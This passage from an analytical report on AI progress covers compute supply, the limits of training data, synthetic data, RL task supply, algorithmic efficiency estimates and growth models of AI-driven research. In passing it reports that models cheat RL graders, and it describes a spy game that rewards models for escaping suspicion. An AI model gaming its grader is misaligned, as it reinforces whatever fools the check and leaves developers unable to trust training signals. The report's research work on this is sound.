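Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5x to 10x a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took OpenAI's o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about 3x in eight months, a rate of about 5x a year. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000x figure weak evidence, because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because in a separate study one reinforcement-learning method improved with compute more than twice as fast as another.

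The two positions can be reconciled. If a capability needs 100 times the compute per answer, a 5x to 10x annual fall in cost returns the price of an answer to its original level in two to three years. Heavy use of inference compute therefore gives early access to a capability at a high price, but advancing the frontier by this method alone would require another large increase in the cost of each answer every year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the price of a fixed benchmark score had fallen very quickly, even though much of the progress at the frontier had come from more expensive models.

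Cost per task can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a week's work should take more computation than an hour's. Redwood Research also estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this proportion hasn't risen as horizons have grown. This is good evidence that cost doesn't yet prevent companies from using AI on METR-style tasks, though the estimate doesn't include the time people spend checking the results.

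The supply of chips may limit this kind of use before the price does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better chips and software helped capacity for running agents grow 4.6x in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6x. But chips that are serving customers can't be used for training or experiments.

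### Which limits bind when

Within three months, a developer can add little hardware beyond what it has already ordered. Installing delivered chips takes a few weeks to about three months. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5x a year, it grows only about 26% in a quarter. The lenders behind Anthropic's $35 billion chip purchase are releasing the money in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

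Developers can rent or reassign existing chips much faster than they can add new chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025, so this contract could add up to 30%. A developer can also double the size of its final training run, from 10% to 20% of its R&D compute, by cutting the compute for all other R&D by a ninth. Training compute can therefore make a large one-time jump within three months, even when the total supply of chips has barely changed.

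Over a year, the main limits are memory, packaging and the data centres already under construction. A company that decides in late 2026 to build a record-breaking site is unlikely to have it by late 2027. Over two or three years, grid connections and outside financing matter more, and the largest developers start to run out of other companies' compute to take over. By about 2030, the limit is how much of the world's output people are willing to spend on AI. Delay between training steps would start to matter only in the early 2030s, if training compute were still growing 4x or 5x a year.

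## Accounts of training data and feedback

METR found no sign that data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Over longer periods, data could limit progress even if chips and power keep growing, because a developer needs more text to make good use of more compute. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, restate the scaling law behind Chinchilla, which separates the two:

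$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the floor. More parameters shrink only the second term, and more training tokens shrink only the third.

Suppose each of those terms adds 0.10 to the loss and both exponents are 0.3. With 100 times the compute, a developer can use ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which halves both terms and reduces their sum from 0.20 to 0.10. Without more text, the developer can only make the model 100 times larger, and the sum falls to 0.125. More compute alone cannot bring it below 0.10.

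Chinchilla's recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is about $6ND$, so putting $N = D/20$ into that formula gives the text a run needs:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, apply this formula to a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of Gemini Ultra's, and get 13 trillion tokens. The other rows below use the same formula.

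| Training run | Compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Largest run in late 2026, if the trend held | 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 to 6 trillion | 100 to 115 trillion |
| Epoch AI's projected run for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |

These are the amounts the recipe calls for, and real models can use different amounts. Reinforcement learning also uses some of the compute, which reduces the need for text.

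### The stock of human text

If training compute grows 5x a year, the need for text grows by the square root of that, or about 2.2x a year. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, reports that the web grows by only about 3% a year.

In the 2024 version of their study, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, holds 130 trillion tokens, and that all the pages Google indexes hold 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Closed platforms and private messages would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

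Much web text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could keep 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates, and that training on the remaining text several times could have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. Keeping a quarter of 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives about 380 trillion, close to their central estimate of 400 trillion.

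They projected that a single training run, using about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would need the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At five times that ratio, the shortage would come a year earlier.

The forecast still looks reasonable if compute has stayed on trend. Starting from 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026 and growing 5x a year, the largest training run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the summer of 2028.

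The datasets that developers disclose are much smaller. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2026, Arcee's Trinity Large used 17 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and the German-English model Soofi S used about 27 trillion, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). At the historical growth rate of 2.4x a year, 15 trillion would have become 86 trillion in those two years. But these developers have far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't publish their dataset sizes, so the figures can't show whether frontier developers are short of text.

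### Getting more from the same text

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier work in which up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Gains continued until roughly 16 passes and had stopped by 40.

Too many passes can make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, capture this by adding a penalty to the loss:

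$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

$R$ is the number of passes, $U$ is the number of unique tokens, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to experiments. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. A developer that uses extra compute to train a larger model can therefore repeat its text fewer times for the same penalty.

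Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when training on only 200 million tokens. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorisation. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (an ensemble). The standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match their best ensemble, and 5.17 times as much to match the best result they extrapolate for unlimited compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency on 100 million tokens.

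A fivefold gain would postpone a text shortage at the frontier by about two years, since the need for text grows 2.2x a year. But a frontier run needs roughly 500,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict by extrapolation that the gain persists beyond that.

Developers can also buy data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to type ordinary text full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Buyers instead want records of skilled work, which the public web mostly lacks. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (around $1,400) for a complete record of a work task. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year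 on companies' internal messages and documents, paying $100,000 to $2 million for each medium-sized company's data. At those prices, $1 billion would buy data from between 500 and 10,000 companies.

Spending on training data is a weak indicator of how useful the data is. Huxiu reports that developers have started testing whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers after finding their data disorganised.

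### Text written by models

Models can write new training text in almost any quantity. They generated more than 8 trillion tokens of the material prepared for Trinity Large, mostly by rewriting web pages. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-focused model trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion generated by other models. The share of model-generated text reached 64% late in training.

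Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 small models to test when synthetic data helps. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and model-written textbooks were clearly worse. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad text, which good filtering would also do. The fitted curves also suggest that larger models benefit less.

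*It's All Training* (2026) used existing models to write an entire training set from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters did much better when trained on this set than on web data. But the models that wrote the text had presumably learned from far more human writing. The result shows that a small model can learn efficiently from existing ones, but not that frontier models can advance this way.

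The main danger is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human text. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 human documents, and a model writes 1,000 documents, each with the same chance of including it. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact ($0.999^{1000} = 0.37$). If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn the fact, and neither can any model after it.

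*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models don't collapse if each generation adds its output to the original human data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that some damage generally persists in mixtures of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement arises because the second study held the total amount of data fixed, so generated examples replaced real ones. A developer that has already used all its human text is instead choosing between adding generated text and adding nothing.

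Kang and colleagues saw no damage from rewritten pages, but mixtures with invented textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. They tested only one generation, so their experiments can't show what happens after many.

### Tasks with a reliable check

Model-generated data is more valuable when something other than the model can check whether it is correct. If a model writes 100 proofs and a program confirms that two are valid, the developer can reinforce the methods that produced those two. AlphaZero learned board games this way, by playing against itself under rules that determine the winner.

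Reinforcement learning needs much less human text than pretraining, but it needs tasks with reliable graders. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell such tasks. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated workplaces, websites or code projects in which models attempt tasks. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

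Tasks also stop being useful for training once a model masters them. The training algorithm compares successful and failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 12%. As models improve, developers need a steady supply of harder tasks, and they use up the old ones sooner when progress is faster.

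AI can help to build training environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which agents deliberately break a working computer set-up to create a repair task. It is easy to check whether the repair succeeded by testing whether the set-up works again. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi used agents to write long programming tasks and their tests, then looked for ways a model could cheat.

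Quality limits the supply of reinforcement learning (RL) tasks more than quantity does. Barber and Denain's interviewees named cheating by models as a top concern, since training reinforces whatever fools the grader. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues for fewer, carefully built tasks. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in this view. But by its estimate, which Barber and Denain cite, each task uses about $2,400 in compute, so a bad $200 task wastes far more than its price.

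### When nobody can check the answer quickly

A program can test a piece of code in seconds, so a developer with enough chips can generate millions of graded attempts. Because no program can reliably score a business strategy or an essay, developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written by experts. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that a data company might hire management consultants to write the criteria for slide presentations. A model trained on these criteria learns what consultants approve of, which may differ from what persuades a client.

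*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to avoid relying on human judgment by turning open-ended tasks into a game with a hidden spy. Models earn rewards for escaping suspicion or for identifying the spy, and the program can check the answer because it assigned the role. The reward is exact, but it measures success at the game, and text that fools the other players isn't necessarily good.

Some outcomes are clear but slow to arrive, such as whether a drug works or a product sells. The table shows how long 100 rounds of learning would take if each round used the results of the previous one, not counting the time needed to update the model. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog guessed that developers want about 100 rounds.

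| Wait for each result | Rounds in a year | Time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 53,000 | 17 hours |
| 8 hours | 1,100 | 33 days |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 12 | 8 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 50 years |

More chips allow more attempts in each round but don't shorten the wait for results. The length of a round depends on how long the result takes, which can be much less than the time a person would need for the task. If an agent writes a month's worth of code in five hours and tests can check it immediately, the developer can still run several rounds a day.

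Developers can partly avoid the wait for slow results by using old records. Micro1 sells company data frozen at a past date, so that a model can practise in a simulation of the company as it was then. These records show the results of the decisions people made, but not what would have happened if the model had decided differently.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Slow feedback would matter less if skills learned on mathematics and code carried over to everything else. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. One trained on 5,000 maths problems with an automatic check, and the other on 5,000 open-ended chat requests with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences.

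| Test | Before training | Maths with a check | Chat with predicted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 59% | 83% | 82% |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 4% | 30% | 61% |
| Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) | 27% | 64% | 79% |

Maths training carried over fully to programming and partly to chat. A model trained on 46 times as many automatically checkable questions did no better at chat, also scoring 30% on AlpacaEval 2.

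The two methods gave almost the same gains in mathematics, even though the chat requests came with no correct answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bringing out abilities that the small model already had, and a frontier model may have less to bring out. The chat tests also cover single replies, judged by another AI, so they provide little evidence about decisions whose consequences appear weeks later.

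People who build training tasks report limited transfer. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maths tasks carry over less well than others, and ChinaTalk describes developers buying separate environments for many fields because the gains are often specific to one. If transfer were strong, developers would have less reason to pay for separate environments for spreadsheets, legal work and sales software. METR's judgment tasks suggest some progress outside checkable work, but nobody outside the developers knows how much came from transfer rather than from training on similar tasks.

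Data is more likely to make progress uneven than to slow all of it, at least until about 2028. AI can keep improving at mathematics and code as long as developers can produce hard tasks with sound checks. It will probably improve later and less predictably at work where results are slow or disputed. Robotics also lacks a public stock of data comparable to the text on the web, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out. People often have to record examples by steering a robot through each task.

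A shortage of pretraining text would have broader effects, because every later stage of training builds on the pretrained model. It would slow progress in most fields if repeating text, using ensembles and training on generated text were much less effective at frontier scale than in small experiments.

Uneven progress could also slow AI research itself. An agent can find out within minutes whether a program runs faster, but some methods can be shown to work only in a full-size training run. Five runs as long as Llama 3.1's would take a year if each had to wait for the results of the previous one.

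## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Better methods let a developer get more from the same chips and text, so progress could continue if either ran short. Outsiders can't count methods as they can chips, so they compare how much training compute different models used to reach the same performance.

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the image-recognition network AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7x a year. The best-known estimates for language models are higher but range widely, from 3x to 60x a year.

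### Fitting performance against compute

The simplest method fixes a score and tracks, over time, the smallest amount of compute that has reached it.

The other common method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the statistical method behind the ECI, used

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $C_m$ is a model's capability score and $F_m$ is its training compute. The constant $k$ measures how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute.

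To find $k$, the researchers used Meta's Llama models. Each generation of Llama comes in several sizes that share the same methods, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average was $k = 0.168$. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 5.9$$

or about 6x a year. Because $k$ is in the exponent, small errors in it matter a great deal. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x. With statistical error included, the range is 1x to 50x.

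An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), used more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly 3x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found much faster gains for 2023 to 2025. It tracked the least compute needed to reach each of 13 scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median gain was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three and adds its own guess.

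| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, benchmark scores | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher's overall judgment | Catching up with a known score | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Software's estimated share of AI progress depends on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency is used. If training compute grows 5x a year, software accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale if efficiency improves 3x a year, and 59% if it improves 10x a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress.

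All of these estimates could be badly wrong. The 2024 study assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the fit can't properly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Epoch AI, whose researchers led both of Ho's studies, accepts that this is a serious problem.

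### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's high figures measure how quickly later models match an existing score, which is easier than reaching a new one. A developer trying to match a score can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

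Catch-up figures can also overstate general progress when the earlier model's developer used compute inefficiently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after xAI's Grok 3 and scored in the same range with an estimated one-tenth of the compute, but methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Similarly, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million.

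One commenter suspected that Scher's result came from including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. A comparison of two Alibaba models also supports rapid catch-up. A small Qwen3 model beat a Qwen2.5 model from 7.5 months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40x reduction in compute per year.

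However, the Qwen3 model was a reasoning model that cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher counts only training compute, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from using more compute for each answer. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the benchmark questions or similar ones.

Catch-up rates help predict how soon smaller developers will be able to copy a capability. At 20x a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now. Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve. The estimates of 3x to 10x are more relevant to that question.

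Those estimates miss much of what happens after pretraining, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use there. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models brought a one-time gain on some benchmarks, equivalent to using about 10x the training compute. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training methods at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, but there is too little public data to estimate a rate.

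### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes, such as a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), saved less than half the compute.

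The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, an older type of network, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x as efficient. When the researchers included outside estimates for innovations they didn't test, the total was still less than 100x, while the 2024 study's growth rate implies 22,000x over the same period.

They found a likely explanation when they trained larger models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained more from extra compute than the LSTM did. With $C$ as training compute in FLOP and 1.9 as the floor, the fitted curves were

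$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs:

| Compute used by the transformer | Extra compute for the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6x | Experiment |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37x | Slight extrapolation for the LSTM |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 220x | Extrapolation |
| 10²² FLOP | 3,200x | Extrapolation |

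Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 3,360x from 2012 to 2023 at the scale of 2023's notable models, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla's balance between parameters and training text, both of which helped more as compute grew. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

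The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

### What happens if compute stops growing

If training compute grows 4x a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by $4^{0.39}$, or 1.7x a year, even without new algorithms. Suppose measured efficiency is rising 3x a year and this effect contributes a factor of 1.7. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise only about 1.8x a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from under 8 months to about 15.

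On fixed hardware, discoveries would probably slow too, because researchers can't always recognise a good method in a small trial. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas may look useless until someone tries them in a large run. Software progress could continue, but probably not at its recent speed.

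How much it would slow is very uncertain, because the experiments were tiny and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can move the total gain from 3,360x to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x, even when the curves match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two architectures. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at only 10x to 50x at large scale.

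The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which may depend less on scale. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for the same benchmark performance by 12x, compared with 3.7x for better recipes.

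Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so they overlapped as well. Patel and Han warn that a carefully chosen dataset may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also point out that some recipe changes save little compute but keep very large training runs from failing.

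If progress comes mainly from data, fixed hardware would be less of an obstacle, because automated researchers could filter text, build new training tasks and test the results in many small runs. Epoch AI thinks both data and scale matter, but doubts that either fully explains the measured gains.

### What prices show

Prices provide a second measure of efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove those effects, the researchers looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. The cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

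*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 3x figure and the 2024 estimate for pretraining alongside a guess of 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 3x figure agrees with the 2024 estimate but only weakly confirms it, because the 2024 estimate measures the compute needed to train a model and the 3x figure measures the cost of running one. A developer can trade one for the other by training a smaller model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

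Other price studies disagree widely. Epoch AI reports that the cost of completing tasks with AI has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the price per token at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of only 1.7 a year. It didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

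Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for a given level of performance, while Zhu estimates the typical list price across all the models on sale. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes. The small Qwen3 model, for example, cost about as much per token as the older one but more per task.

Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task didn't establish a decline or rule one out. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test Epoch's figure of 13x.

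Zhu's checks also raise a problem for estimates based on training compute. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old and new models on Zhu's capability scale showed signs of leaked answers. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking, but under one method it cut the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate also depends on the distances between models, not just their order, so leaked answers could distort it.

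### How much room is left

Some sources of efficiency will run out. Developers can correct the balance between parameters and text only once. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were filtered from the same web archive, and each round of filtering leaves less bad text to remove. Developers may have barely used other sources. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel writes that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. If they haven't, a method that lets them learn from far less could bring large gains.

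No accepted theory gives the minimum compute needed for a given capability, and nobody can infer it from past growth. If efficiency grew 3x a year, a remaining gain of 10x would be used up in about two years, and one of 10,000x in more than eight. The record so far could look the same in both cases. Hernandez and Brown suggested that a doubling only every five years, or 1.15x a year, would be a clear sign that progress had slowed. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57x a year, one of the lowest for language models, is well above that.

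## Growth models and what they say about limits

The past record doesn't reveal how much efficiency is left to find. Researchers can use growth models to work out what follows from different assumptions about how research effort turns into better software, including whether AI that does research would keep accelerating progress or only speed it up for a while.

### The basic model

The usual starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let $A$ be the level of software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and $R$ the research input. Software then grows at the proportional rate

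$$g_A = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the research input raises the pace by a factor of only $2^{0.6}$, or 1.5. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same research effort yields 29% slower growth after each doubling of $A$.

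With constant research input, only $A$ changes, so growth slows but never stops. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the last, or 1.41 times if $\beta$ is 0.5. If the first doubling takes 8 months, the fourth takes almost two years.

If research input grows exponentially at a rate $g_R$, software can grow steadily. The growth rate stays constant when $R^{\lambda}$ rises exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which requires $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. Rearranging gives

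$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = r\,g_R$$

This $r$ is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If $r$ is 1.2 and research input doubles every year, software doubles every 10 months. Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. For example, if software gets ahead of the research input, $A^{\beta}$ outgrows $R^{\lambda}$ and growth slows.

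Progress can stay exponential even as ideas get harder to find, because rapid growth in staff and compute can make up for the difficulty. That growth can't last. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year, and a company of 5,000 people that kept this up for ten years would employ more than 20 million. Software progress has to slow unless something else replaces growth in hiring.

### When AI supplies the research labour

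AI could take over. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, so suppose AI does all the research and its labour rises in proportion to $A$. Substituting $R = cA$ into the equation, where $c$ is a constant, gives

$$g_A = k\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with $A$ if $\lambda > \beta$, that is, if $r > 1$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.75, $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long. In the table, both cases start with a doubling time of 4 months.

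| | $r = 1.2$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 5th doubling | 3.0 months | 6.1 months |
| Time for the 10th doubling | 2.1 months | 10 months |
| Time for the 20th doubling | 1.1 months | 29 months |
| Total time for 5 doublings (32x) | 17 months | 25 months |
| Total time for 10 doublings (about 1,000x) | 30 months | 67 months |
| Total time for 20 doublings (about 1 million x) | 45 months | 21 years |

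In the first case, the formula reaches infinity after 60 months, but the acceleration is gradual at first, and the pace takes ten doublings to double. During the first year, the two cases would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements.

An $r$ below 1 also doesn't rule out a long burst of fast progress. Suppose that automation suddenly multiplies research input by ten. With $\lambda = 0.6$, software progress becomes four times as fast. If $r$ is 0.8, each doubling of software then takes longer than the last, but software improves 10,000-fold before progress slows to its original pace. Much of what happens in the first few years therefore depends on the size of the initial jump, even though the acceleration only sustains itself if $r$ is above 1.

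### Estimates of r

While software and research input both grow steadily, $r$ is the ratio of their growth rates. The economist Karthik Tadepalli calculates it this way in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get 2.5x a year and puts staff growth at about 2.4x a year. Taking logarithms gives $r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07$. He also collects other published estimates:

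| Evidence | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision (used by Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (separate estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Tadepalli's four sources also give different results. $r$ would be 1.36 using only the source based on the price of running models, and about 0.1 using only the gains that don't depend on the scale of training.

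The choice of research input affects $r$ just as much. Tadepalli counts staff, but experiments also need computing power, which grew about 4x a year at OpenAI. If staff and compute were weighted equally, research input would have grown about 3.1x a year and $r$ would be 0.82. Cunningham and colleagues suggest weighting each input by its share of research spending, but developers don't publish those shares.

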